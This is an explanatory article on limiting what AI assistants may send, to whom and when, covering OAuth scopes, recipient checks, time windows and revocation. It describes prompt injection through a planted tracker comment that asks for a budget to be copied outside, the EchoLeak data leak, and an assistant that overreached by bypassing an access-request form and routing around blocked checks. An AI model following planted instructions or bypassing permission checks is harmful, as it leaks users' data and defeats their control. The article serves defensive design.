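# Bounded recurring permissions for AI assistants: recipient, channel, time window and preview

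## Standing permissions, broad and bounded

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that does things for a person as well as answering questions. It can read the person's mail, write replies, post in a team chat or pay for an order. It reaches each service through a connector (some products call it a plugin), which the person sets up by signing in to the mailbox, calendar or shop account. Once the connector works, the assistant can technically do a great deal, and somebody has to decide what it may do.

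People give that permission in two forms. A one-off approval covers a single proposed action and lapses once the assistant has taken it. A standing permission stays in force and covers future actions without a new approval each time. It can be broad or bounded. "You may send email for me" is broad because it limits only the type of action. A bounded permission also limits the recipient (any person, group, account or system that receives the message), the channel (the app, account and sending identity the assistant uses), the time window in which the assistant may act, or, if the user has seen a preview, the content.

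### Reading, drafting, proposing, sending

An assistant typically reads some material, drafts something based on it, proposes an action and then carries it out. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a case from a product launch in which the assistant noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Everything up to the proposal happens inside the user's own accounts, where the user can take their time correcting it, but once the invoice is sent, someone else has it.

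Product makers have largely settled on three ways to handle an action that an AI assistant proposes: allow it, ask the user, or block it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, labels them "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", and suggests that a company might let Claude search and summarize email but not send any. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes the same three options in OpenAI's product. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, Anthropic calls them allow, ask and deny. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so under such a scheme a user who blocks all email cannot then make an exception for one client.

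The word "allow" obscures the difference between a one-off approval and a standing permission. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser extension, lists "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Allow once" and "Always allow". The labels differ by only a few words, but "always" covers every later action of the same kind, including ones nobody has anticipated.

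Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin reduce any permission system to two questions, what the assistant can access and when it must ask for approval. The questions are independent, so an assistant can have access to a whole mailbox and still have to ask before sending each message. However, constant requests can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading.

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a consumer assistant that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model was supposed to ask the user to confirm before finalizing "actions that affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test on 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that required confirmation. On certain sites, including email services, Operator also paused whenever the user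 went idle or left the page. The confirmation rule relied on the user being at the screen, ready to answer. Lasting permissions have since become a practical question because always-on assistants work while their users are elsewhere. Examples include the dots that OpenAI launched in September 2026 and now offers to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

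### The Friday summary

Suppose a user runs a project for an outside client. Every Friday at 16:00 until 31 March, the assistant emails a summary of the project's status to one contact at the client, Daniel Ortiz. It collects the week's changes from the project tracker, writes them up on a page and sends the page from the user's work address. OpenAI advertises its Scheduled Tasks feature with a very similar job, in which ChatGPT checks websites and dashboards each morning, summarizes what changed and sends a report.

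If the user sets this up in December 2026 and the first summary goes out on Friday 8 January 2027, the last of the twelve emails goes out on 26 March. A bounded permission would name Daniel Ortiz as the only recipient, the work address as the only channel, and Fridays at 16:00 until 31 March as the time window.

The broader permission "May send email for me" would do the job just as well and take less effort to set up, but it would also let the assistant write to Daniel's manager, or to another client in the same address book. The assistant could copy in the whole project mailing list. It could answer a recruiter, accept a supplier's quote or cancel a subscription, at three in the morning or in June, long after the project has ended. Email can also give access to other systems. In one of OpenAI's Operator examples, the user has it write an email asking for a password reset. The assistant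 might do none of this, but if it did, the permission would give no reason to stop it. As Anthropic notes, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so a broad permission extends as far as the user's own powers.

The difference is countable. The figures below are invented for illustration, and cover the period from 8 January to 31 March.

| | "May send email for me" | Friday summary to Daniel Ortiz |
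|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 400 | 1 |
| Channels (work, personal and shared team mailbox) | 3 | 1 |
| Days | 83 | 12 |
| Combinations of contact, channel and day | 99,600 | 12 |

If anything, the left-hand column understates what the broad permission allows. The permission covers addresses outside the contact list, allows any number of emails a day, and does not end on 31 March.

The table does not show that the broad permission is 8,300 times as risky, because most of those combinations will never occur and the ones that do will not be equally bad. For Operator, OpenAI graded actions by the harm they could do and by how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the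 wrong date. The reminder concerns only the user, so it would fill a single cell in a table like the one above, but it might have been the most dangerous of the 13 errors.

The right-hand column has a related weakness. Twelve emails to the right person can still contain anything, including the user's profit margin on the project or a paragraph about another client, and one such email could do more damage than a hundred stray meeting reminders. The count measures how many combinations of person, account and day the user has approved without considering them, which is useful to know but different from expected harm.

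### Least privilege, and how authority goes astray

The narrow version follows what security engineers call least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. For the Friday summary, that means the assistant can read one project tracker and send to one address, but can't open the personal mailbox or the salary folder. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, written by a practitioner who builds such systems, describes the idea as delegating "a task, not a role", meaning one named action on one named resource, with an expiry. OpenAI describes a similar approach for the agents it sets up inside companies, each of which gets only the knowledge and system access its job requires.

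The systems that connect assistants to other services make this harder than it sounds. Most of them use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The service gives the program a token, a string of characters that the program sends with each request. The token has scopes, which Slack's *Guide to automation rules for app approval* defines as the permissions that determine what information an app can access and how it can use it. For the Friday summary, the mail service would typically issue a token with a scope such as "send mail", which would not restrict the recipient to Daniel Ortiz or the day to Friday.

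So the finer limits usually have to be set elsewhere, often in the assistant's own settings, and changing one layer does not change the other. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that changing an app permission does not revoke access they have already granted at the provider. Switching the mail connector from "Always allow" to "Always ask" changes when the assistant asks for approval, but the token still allows it to send to anyone. Biometric Update points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request one action on one resource instead of a whole category. Even then, somebody has to decide what the user may delegate, and the receiving service has to enforce it.

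People care about the unused reach of a token because of two hazards. One is prompt injection, in which material the assistant reads contains hidden instructions that it may follow as if they came from the user. Suppose a subcontractor can comment in the project tracker, and one comment tells any AI system to attach the budget spreadsheet and copy an outside address. The assistant sees that comment every week because its job is to read the tracker. With the broad permission, the budget can go to the outside address. With the permission bounded to Daniel Ortiz, the copy to the outside address fails, but the budget could still reach Daniel, who should not have it either.

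Makers can reduce this risk but have not yet eliminated it. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions, and the model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, 47% with only a warning in its instructions, and 23% in the final release. Those numbers are nearly two years old and come from a set of known attacks, so they are a poor guide to today's rates. In December 2026, though, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* still warned that OpenAI's protections against malicious instructions in emails, websites and documents do not eliminate the risk.

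The other hazard, the confused deputy problem, is older than AI assistants. Someone steers a trusted program, in this case the assistant, into using its authority on their behalf. The mail service receives a valid token for the user's account and delivers the message, with no sign that the subcontractor's comment, not the user, prompted it. Prompt injection is one way to confuse the deputy, but Biometric Update lists more ordinary ones, such as a deadline or a persuasive colleague.

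In the article's opening anecdote, the author's team was testing a workplace assistant that filed requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. No attacker was involved. The assistant was trying to help under time pressure and overreached, meaning it acted beyond what the user had asked for or allowed. The author's remedy is to have the application refuse the call whatever prompted it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code, where the program enforces the permission rules and written instructions only influence what the model attempts. Telling an assistant "only ever email Daniel" therefore doesn't prevent it from emailing anyone else, although the result is the same when the assistant complies.

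### What changes when the action recurs

Recurring emails raise difficulties that a single email does not, beginning with the user's absence. At 16:00 on a Friday in February, the user may be on a train. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and describe how oversight weakens in such conditions. A supervisor may see only the final output, although the events that mattered happened earlier, in a retrieval step or a call to another service. The copy in the sent folder shows what Daniel received but not the tracker comment that shaped it. An absent user may also be wrong about whether the assistant is still working. Tom's Guide warns that pausing one of OpenAI's dots may leave separately scheduled tasks running until the user stops each of them.

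When a task recurs, the best precaution also depends on whether its errors are independent or share a cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each weekly summary has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in twelve weeks is 1 − 0.98¹², or a little over one in five. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the user set the task up wrongly, so that the assistant reads the wrong project's tracker every week and all twelve emails are bad. The expected number of bad emails is 0.24 in both cases, but the sensible precaution differs. Reading the first email before it goes out catches the set-up fault and prevents the other eleven bad emails. The same check does little against independent errors, lowering the expected number from 0.24 to 0.22, and only regular checking would help. A real task will have some of each kind of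 error, and the user generally does not know the proportions.

The last difficulty is that the user grants permission before the content exists. In December the user can fully settle the recipient, the sending address and the hours, but cannot read the summary that will go out on 5 March. The user can only look at a sample and choose which sources the assistant draws on. By March the tracker may hold a note about a dispute with Daniel's firm. The assistant could then send an accurate summary that the user would have wanted to stop, even though it went to the right person at the right time and within every limit the user set.

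The cautious approach is to grant no standing permission to send messages. Tom's Guide recommends letting the assistant draft messages but having the user approve the exact wording and recipients of every message. For the Friday summary, this means twelve approvals, each taking perhaps a minute. If the user is out of reach at 16:00 on a Friday, Daniel Ortiz gets no summary that day.

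## Limits on who receives a message and through which channel

When the user isn't there to check each email, a program can do it and send the email only if Daniel Ortiz is the sole recipient. The program finds the address for the name, lists everyone who would receive the message, compares that list with the people the user allowed, and blocks the message if the list includes anyone else.

### From a name to a list of people

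Suppose a user has two contacts named Daniel at a client. Daniel Ortiz runs the project. Daniel Okoro works in purchasing and will negotiate next year's price, so he should not see notes on the user's costs. The user tells the assistant to "send it to Daniel". Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a connector that lets AI assistants draft messages in Gmail using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connectors. The drafting tool accepts only a plain email address for each recipient, without a name. If the user hasn't specified an address, the model has to choose between daniel.ortiz@client.example and daniel.okoro@client.example.

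Search tools help an assistant guess the recipient, but the guess can still be wrong. According to Slack, a workplace chat service, an assistant using its connector can look people up by email address, user ID or part of a name. A search for part of a name can return several Daniels, and the model then picks one from context. It will probably pick the right one on most Fridays, but if the tracker fills up one week with notes about a late purchase order, it may pick Daniel Okoro by mistake.

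It is safer for the user to identify the recipient once, while present. The user picks Daniel Ortiz from the two entries, and the program stores his address and uses it every week. Slack's reference page *chat.postMessage method* similarly advises developers to always use an ID, never a username. Stored addresses can become outdated. Microsoft describes an Outlook warning for cases where a colleague's address no longer exists but the sender's auto-complete list still supplies it.

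A program that checks an email's recipients must first collect them from three fields, "to", "cc" and "bcc". Google's drafting tool has all three. Nylas, a company that sells developers an interface to mail services, publishes sample code that joins the three lists before checking them. The sample also includes a dry run, in which the assistant composes the email and picks the recipients but the program sends nothing, so that a developer can review the choices. The dry run reports only the "to" addresses. A blind copy to Daniel Okoro would pass the check, because the sample approves whole companies, and the review would not show it.

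One group address can reach hundreds of people. Outlook warns senders about this with short notes called MailTips, which Microsoft illustrates with a message about to reach 438 people. A program can also request MailTips from Microsoft for a list of addresses before sending. For a mailing list, Microsoft can return the total number of members and the number outside the organization, among other details. From these counts, the program may learn that a list has 14 members, three of them external, but not whether Daniel Okoro is one of them. In Slack, an assistant can retrieve the user IDs of everyone in a conversation with a tool added in May 2026 (Slack, 2026).

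People who aren't listed as recipients can still receive what the assistant sends. If the assistant puts the summary in a calendar event, every invitee gets it. If it links to a file, everyone with access to the file can read it, even if the email wasn't sent to them. Google tells developers to upload files over 25 MB to Drive, its file store, and put a link in the message, so the file's sharing settings determine who can see it. When Google's tool drafts a reply, it joins the new text to the original message, so a person newly copied in also receives what the others wrote before.

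Suppose one Friday the model addresses the summary to Daniel Ortiz, copies in the client's project list and links to the status page. The list has 14 members, including Ortiz. Six people besides the user can open the page, and two of them are not on the list. The message has only two addresses, but 16 people can read the summary or the linked page.

### Comparing and stopping

Let R be the set of people who would receive the message and A the set the user allowed. The program may send the message only if everyone in R is also in A (R ⊆ A). In the example, A contains only Daniel Ortiz, so 15 of the 16 people in R are not in A and the program does not send the message.

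An empty set also passes that test. If the program requests the members of a list, gets no answer and records no members, R is empty and passes. Unknown membership therefore has to count as failing the test. PraisonAI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, similarly blocks a message if its check on outgoing messages crashes. However, if the developer never sets up a policy, the toolkit allows every message so that older programs keep working.

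Nylas's sample code rejects the whole message if it finds an unapproved address on the copy line, rather than removing the address and sending the rest. This is the better response to the subcontractor's comment in the project tracker, because removing only the outside address would still send the budget to Daniel Ortiz. But rejection stops the budget from being sent only because the attacker also wanted an extra recipient. If the comment had requested only the attachment, the email would have passed the recipient check.

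### Address, domain, group or relationship

The user can specify the allowed recipients in several ways, and each fails in a different way. For the Friday summary, the user could limit recipients to Daniel Ortiz's exact address, anyone at the client's domain, the members of the client's project list, or a group defined by relationship, such as "the client's project team". The table shows what a program would do under each limit.

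| Who would receive the email | Exact address | Domain | Group | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ortiz | Sends | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Daniel Okoro in purchasing | Stops | Sends | Stops | Depends on who counts as the team |
| Daniel Ortiz, with a blind copy to an outside address | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A subcontractor the client has just added to its list | Stops | Stops | Sends | Depends on who counts as the team |
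| A new person who has taken over Ortiz's address | Sends | Sends | Sends | Sends if the records are out of date |

An exact address is the tightest of these limits, but it identifies a mailbox, not the person reading it. If Daniel Ortiz leaves in February and the client gives his address to someone else, the check still passes every Friday. The person reading a role address, such as projects@client.example, changes often. The user also has to maintain the list. If Ortiz goes on holiday and wants his deputy to get the summary, the assistant can't send it to her until the user adds her address.

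Nylas recommends domains as the default, saying that most assistants in live use need to reach only one or two, the company's own and the customer's. It also notes a weakness, "a correct domain on the wrong person", which fits Daniel Okoro's case. If the client were a sole trader using a public mail provider, allowing that domain would let the assistant message millions of strangers.

To catch wrong-person errors, Nylas suggests at least 14 days of dry runs, with someone checking the recipients by hand before the assistant goes live. That would give a useful sample for an assistant that answers hundreds of customers a day, but only two emails for the Friday summary. For a job like the summary, it makes more sense to approve full addresses instead of domains, which Nylas describes as a swap within the same check. For a sales assistant that writes to any prospect, Nylas advises dropping the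 domain check and relying on a volume cap, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients.

If a permission is limited to a group, whoever manages the group decides who gets the email. The client's administrator can add a subcontractor to the project list on Tuesday, and the subcontractor will get Friday's summary. The program could save the member list when the user grants permission and stop if the list changes. It should compare member IDs, which Slack's member list makes possible, because the number of members stays the same when one person leaves and another joins. But each legitimate new member would then delay the summary until the user, who may be unavailable, approves the change.

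A limit such as "my team" matches how people talk, and in principle it is the only one of the four limits that stays current when people change jobs. It needs a record of who is on the team. A company directory may list departments and managers, but the people on one project can come from different departments and firms. Without a record of the team, the model has to judge who belongs, and the limit becomes just another written instruction.

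### Replies and forwarding

Replies complicate recipient limits because the recipients come from someone else's message. Suppose Daniel Ortiz answers the summary with a question and copies in Daniel Okoro and four colleagues. A reply to all would go to six people. The domain limit allows it, but the exact-address limit blocks it, even though Ortiz added the others and might be annoyed if the reply left them out.

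Nylas suggests that the program take a reply's recipients from the original message's sender and reply-to fields and ignore any address the model proposes, so that a hidden instruction in the email can't add one. PraisonAI has a comparable setting called "origin", which allows the assistant to answer in the conversation the request came from. Under both rules, a stranger who messages the user first becomes an approved recipient of the answer. An email's sender also controls its reply-to field. These rules are therefore useful alongside a list of allowed people, but are a poor replacement for one.

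A reply can also do harm without reaching anyone new. If the user was blind-copied on a message and the assistant replies to all, the other recipients discover that the user received it. Outlook warns people about this, according to Microsoft's description of MailTips. A recipient check can miss this problem because everyone who gets the reply may well be in the allowed set, and the harm comes from what they learn.

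Forwarding happens after delivery. Daniel Ortiz may have a rule that copies his mail to a deputy or to a private account, and the user's program cannot see that rule. R contains only the receivers the program can find out about, so the user has to leave out of the email anything that must not be forwarded.

### App, account, sender and action

The channel limit covers how the message travels. Besides the app, the account and the name on the message, it has to fix the type of action. For the Friday summary these are email, the work account, the user's own name, and sending. (Slack also calls its group conversations channels. "Slack channel" below always means one of those.)

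Each part can go wrong separately. If the assistant posted the same text in a Slack channel the two firms share, everyone in the channel would receive it. If it sent the message from the user's personal account, the work mailbox would have no copy, and Daniel's answer would go to the personal account. A message from a shared team mailbox would read as a statement by the whole team. The type of action matters because a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it.

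Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that an organization can let a user send mail that appears to come from a colleague, a group or a shared mailbox. An app acting for that user needs a separate permission, Mail.Send.Shared, to do the same, so an assistant without it can send only under the user's own name. An app that runs without a signed-in user can send as anyone in the organization once an administrator has approved it for sending. Administrators can restrict such an app to certain mailboxes, but this restriction doesn't limit whom the app can write to.

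Slack's chat:write.customize permission lets an app post messages that appear to come from another person in the conversation, with that person's photo. Slack says that developers should use it only with that person's agreement and should announce it clearly in advance. It also notes that the app cannot later delete such a message with the usual command. A permission that specifies the recipient and the app but not the sender would not prevent this.

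### What Gmail, Microsoft Graph and Slack can separate

The services themselves enforce some of these limits through OAuth scopes. The table compares the scopes for Gmail, Slack and Microsoft Graph, the interface apps use to reach Outlook mail and other Microsoft services.

| Can the scopes separate... | Gmail | Microsoft Graph | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| drafting from sending? | No | Yes | No scope for drafting alone |
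| sending from reading? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| one recipient from all others? | No | No | No, except by posting to one fixed Slack channel |

In Gmail, an app with the gmail.send scope can send email on the user's behalf and do nothing else. Google lists no scope that lets ordinary apps write drafts without also letting them send email. The narrowest scope that covers drafting, gmail.compose, is described as "Manage drafts and send emails", so an app that only writes drafts must also request permission to send them. Google puts gmail.compose in its most sensitive class and gmail.send one class lower. Its least sensitive class includes a scope for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, which lets them draft and send only when the user interacts with them. That would suit a cautious user, but it doesn't work for messages that must go out when nobody is at the screen.

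Google's own connector for AI assistants works around the missing scope by leaving out any tool for sending mail. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools, which search, label and retrieve mail and create drafts. The model therefore cannot send mail through this connector. However, the connection requires gmail.compose, which also permits sending, so a program that obtained the token could write to anyone.

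Microsoft Graph enforces separate permissions for editing and sending mail. Mail.ReadWrite lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but Microsoft states that it does not include permission to send, which requires Mail.Send. A drafting assistant with only Mail.ReadWrite cannot send email through Graph, whatever tools its maker gives it. However, it can read and delete everything in the user's mailbox, including mail unrelated to Daniel Ortiz.

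Slack has four separate scopes for reading the history of public channels, private channels, group direct messages and one-to-one messages, but a single scope, chat:write, for sending to all of them. An app acting as the user cannot post in a channel the user has not joined. An app can also have its own account, a bot, which needs a further scope to post in public channels it has not joined, as Slack's *chat:write.public scope* sets out. Even if a developer withheld that scope and invited the bot to only one channel, the bot could still start a direct message with a colleague by using the colleague's ID.

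Slack's closest equivalent to a recipient limit is an older mechanism, the incoming webhook, which Slack describes as a way to post from an app to a single channel. If the Friday summary went to a channel shared with the client, a webhook would restrict it more tightly than chat:write does, though new members could still join the channel. Developers who start from sample code may end up with a much looser limit. In Slack's sample app for AI assistants, one of the ready-made prompts posts a message under the user's own name to #general, typically the largest channel in a workspace. The sample also configures the model service never to request approval. This does little harm in a demonstration, where the user has to click the prompt, but the same setting would be a broad permission in an assistant that runs on its own.

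The mail scopes lack a recipient limit because their makers chose to leave it out, not because of a technical barrier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers such a limit in its Simple Email Service, which sends mail for programs. A policy there can restrict the "from" address and the recipients, including CC and BCC. AWS's *Sending policy examples* adds a condition on the date. An account owner could therefore have the mail service enforce the whole Friday permission except the weekday and hour. But the Simple Email Service is not a person's mailbox, and its rules don't limit what an assistant sends through Gmail or Outlook.

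For an ordinary mailbox, the recipient check has to run between the model and the mail service. Nylas has no recipient rules in its interface, and it tells developers to write a single function that every outgoing email must pass through, so that the assistant never contacts the mail provider directly. How to store what the user allowed and how to combine the limits into one decision are separate questions.

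### The same person by another route

A recipient limit holds only on the channels where a program checks it. The assistant can reach anyone who is reachable through at least one of its channels. For example, if the mail connector can write only to Daniel Ortiz but the calendar connector can invite any of the user's 400 contacts, the assistant can still reach all 400.

Such combinations are common. Google offers AI connectors for Drive, Calendar and Chat as well as Gmail, so an assistant that can only draft emails may still be able to upload files and schedule meetings. An invitation with the summary in its description reaches the invitee just as an email does. Slack's built-in assistant, Slackbot, can post messages in Slack and, if members connect a Google or Outlook account, manage their calendars and write their emails. Slack gives administrators one switch for the calendar and another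 for "Draft and send email", so they cannot let Slackbot draft emails without also letting it send them.

A browser is the hardest route to restrict. If the assistant can use a browser in which the user is signed in to webmail, it can open a new message and type in any address. This bypasses the connector's check, and the mail service may be unable to distinguish the request from the user's own click. A check in the browser itself would have to recognize the send button on every site, as well as the "share", "invite" and "submit" buttons that do the same job.

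An assistant can end up on another route without an attacker. When PraisonAI blocks a message, it returns a short notice to the model that the target is not permitted, and the documentation describes a good recovery as switching to an allowed destination or checking with the user. That is sensible if every route has limits. If one has none, an assistant trying to help will use it and bypass the check, as the workplace assistant bypassed the request form.

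PraisonAI reduces the problem by putting the check in the core of the toolkit, so that one rule applies to Telegram, Slack and every other messenger. The rule covers only messages sent with the toolkit's own sending tool, so a message sent through a browser or another program would bypass it. It also compares names letter by letter. A rule that blocks "slack:#exec" would not match the same Slack channel under its ID, if the messenger accepts IDs. This is a good reason to list what the assistant may do and block the rest, since any unlisted name is then blocked, whatever it refers to. For the Friday summary, the user could more simply give the task no browser or calendar.

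Users can also assume that a limit covers more than it does. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists* describes a setting, for companies on its Enterprise+ plan, that stops AI from reading a Slack channel. Members can still have Slackbot send messages there, as Slack notes on the page. An administrator who turns the setting on for a Slack channel about the dispute with Daniel's firm might wrongly assume that AI no longer has any access to it. The setting addresses the risk that details of the dispute turn up in an answer to someone outside the Slack channel, but not the risk that Slackbot posts something there that its members should not see. Slack has other controls for posting, such as read-only Slack channels.

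An assistant can also share information through actions that do not look like sending. An app can attach metadata, extra details for other programs to use, to a Slack message, and Slack notes that any app or user in the workspace can access the metadata. A message to a private channel with two members could then carry the client's name in a field open to the whole workspace. Microsoft has a permission for changing mailbox settings that excludes sending mail, and Gmail has a scope for changing settings and filters. Where those settings include forwarding, one change can send every later message to another address.

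The best-known case is a flaw that could leak data without the assistant sending a message. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could email a user, and when Copilot later drew on that email while answering the user's question, information from the user's files could pass to the outsider without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

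A check on recipients would not have caught this leak, because there was no address line or send command to examine. Limits on what the assistant can read work better against such leaks, since they don't depend on anyone having thought of the route. If the assistant that writes the Friday summary can open only the one project tracker, it can leak only what is in that tracker, though even that might be too much in the dispute with Daniel's firm.

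## Limits on when and how often the assistant may act

Even with the right recipient and channel, the assistant could send the Friday summary too often, or long after the project has ended. A time window such as "Fridays at 16:00 until 31 March" limits both the dates between which the permission is valid and the days and hours when the assistant may use it. The user can also cap the total number of uses and set a minimum gap between emails or a maximum number per day. Any one of these limits alone would still give the assistant wide latitude over when or how often it sends the summary.

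| Limit | Friday summary | What it would allow on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Validity dates | 8 January to 31 March 2027 | Any number of emails, at any hour of those 83 days |
| Permitted days and hours | Fridays, 16:00 to 17:00 | Any number of emails in that hour, every Friday for years |
| Number of uses | 12 | All twelve emails in one minute, or the last one in 2030 |
| Minimum gap | 6 days | About one email a week with no end date, some of them at three in the morning |

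Thinklio's *Agent Governance Model* (2026), a specification for workplace agents that handle mail and calendars, sets permitted hours separately from volume, which it caps per hour or per day. Its list of constraints doesn't include an end date or a limit on total uses, so an agent could keep sending a weekly email for years without violating any of them.

A minimum gap of exactly seven days would fail almost immediately, because a summary sent at 16:04 one Friday would block the next, due at 16:00 the following Friday. A six-day gap avoids this and still gives the user most of a week to notice a bad email before another can follow. If the user asks for a corrected summary in February, the correction uses up one of the twelve permitted emails, and the program blocks the email due on 26 March. It makes more sense to treat a correction as a one-off approval outside the count, especially since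 the six-day gap would block it anyway.

### Clocks and missed runs

Permitted hours depend on which clock the program reads. The open-source toolkit PraisonAI has sample code for a rule that allows messages to an executive Slack channel only between 9:00 and 18:00. The code takes the hour from the machine it runs on, without specifying a time zone. It also doesn't check the day of the week, so it allows messages during those hours on weekends.

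Suppose the user is in London and the server keeps Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which matches London time in winter. A rule like PraisonAI's would work for all twelve summaries, because the last one comes two days before British clocks go forward on 28 March 2027. If the user then renews the permission until June, a job set for 16:00 on the server's clock will start at 17:00 in London after the clocks change. A check that uses London time and closes the window at 17:00 would block every summary from 2 April onward, and no test in January would reveal the problem.

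The program should therefore store a named time zone, such as London's, along with the hour. A job set for 16:00 in London will then run at 16:00 London time even if the user is in New York that week. In London, 01:30 does not occur on the day the clocks go forward and occurs twice on the day they go back, so a nightly job set for that time may skip a run or run twice. A minimum gap of 20 hours between runs would prevent the duplicate. A named time zone doesn't help with holidays, though. The last summary falls on Good Friday, when the user's office is probably closed.

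If the assistant's service is down at 16:00 and recovers at 16:30, it can still send the summary, provided the window is still open. If it recovers on Monday, the window has closed, and the program could skip the run, send late or ask the user. For a status report, skipping and notifying the user seems best, but next Friday's summary should then cover two weeks. Otherwise, an assistant with instructions to collect "the week's changes" would leave out the missed week without telling anyone. A program that catches up on every missed run could send several emails at once after a long outage. The minimum gap would prevent this.

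### Late sends and retries

An action can also start inside the window and finish outside it. Under Thinklio's specification, an agent that needs approval queues the action with a preview, and the request expires after 24 hours by default. If the user approves Friday's summary at noon on Saturday, the agent sends it immediately. This is defensible because Thinklio's permitted hours apply only to actions the agent takes without approval, and the user approved this one. But Daniel Ortiz may wonder why he received a status report at the weekend.

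A late send that nobody has looked at again is harder to defend. Suppose the assistant writes an email on 31 March and asks the mail service to deliver it on 2 April. The request falls inside the validity dates, but the delivery does not. A program that checks the permission only at the time of the request would let the email through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tracking the time of approval, the time of the last check and the number of actions so far, because a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. For the summary, the program should compare the delivery time with the window, and check again just before it hands over the email.

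Sometimes the program can't determine whether it has acted. For example, it sends the request at 16:00 and the connection times out before the mail service responds. The service may have delivered the summary or may never have received the request. Ortiz may get two copies if the program tries again and none if it doesn't.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a retry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) specifies that a service should process the first request with a given key normally. If the same request arrives again after the first has finished, the service should return the earlier result without repeating the action. It should return a conflict error if the first request is still in progress, and an error if the key arrives with different content.

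The rule about different content can cause problems for an assistant built on a language model, which may word the summary differently each time. If the assistant rewrites the email for the retry but keeps the old key, the service rejects it. If it creates a new key, the service treats the retry as a new email and Ortiz may get both versions. So the program should save the finished email and its key before the first attempt and resend exactly those. It can then count keys instead of attempts, so three tries at one summary use up only one of the twelve.

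Keys work only if the service supports them. Jena and Dalal's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expired in August 2025. Most of the organizations it lists as users of the header, such as Stripe and Adyen, handle payments. A service may also delete old keys, so a retry on Monday could count as a new request. Without keys, the program can check the sent folder before it retries, but a Gmail app with only the gmail.send scope can't read that folder. For a status report, I would rather have the program stop and tell the user than risk a duplicate, and stopping matters much more for a payment.

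### How a permission ends

Permissions can end on a fixed date, after a period of disuse, when the job is done, or when the user revokes them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles fixed dates by making the lifetime part of the permission, alongside the resource, the operation and the constraints. If one agent passes a permission to another, the second agent's permission can't outlast the first's (τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ), so if the assistant hands the tracker reading to a helper agent, the helper's access also ends by 31 March. The fixed date also limits the damage from a takeover, since an attacker who gains control on 1 March has at most 31 days.

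Expiry after disuse is common in OAuth. Besides the token that goes with each request, called the access token, the assistant usually holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. OAuth itself has no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, proposes that services tell the app two numbers: how long the user's permission lasts, and how long the app may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. (This too is an Internet-Draft, due to lapse on 9 November 2026 without a renewal.)

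In Watson's example, the user grants access for 10 days and the service requires an exchange at least every 7 days. An exchange on day 7 succeeds, but the refresh token then has only 3 days left because it must not outlast the user's permission. If the app waits until day 8, the exchange fails even though the user's permission has two days left.

A 7-day disuse limit would be too short for the Friday summary. The token would expire if a run started four minutes late or if one Friday was skipped. The program could exchange the token every day to keep it alive, but then the rule would no longer detect disuse. The rule would also miss it if Ortiz stopped reading the summaries in February, because the assistant would still use the permission every week.

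Neither rule ends the permission when the job is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for this problem, in which a token can remain valid after the task is complete. If the project closes on 26 February, a permission valid until 31 March allows four more summaries. The user could add a condition ending the permission when the tracker marks the project as closed. Anyone who can edit the tracker could then end the permission early, which is a minor drawback, but nobody should be able to extend it that way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent assistants, describes a similar one-way rule by Zhu and Wang, in which the user's stated intent can reduce what the assistant may do but never expand it.

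Such rules are rare. The survey covers 435 works, only 72 of which deal with authority. It finds many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire over time.

### Why revocation can lag

If the user learns of the dispute with Daniel's firm at 15:50 on a Friday and revokes the assistant's access to the mailbox, the 16:00 summary may still go out. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a service revokes only the refresh token, the assistant can't get a new access token but can keep using its current one until it expires.

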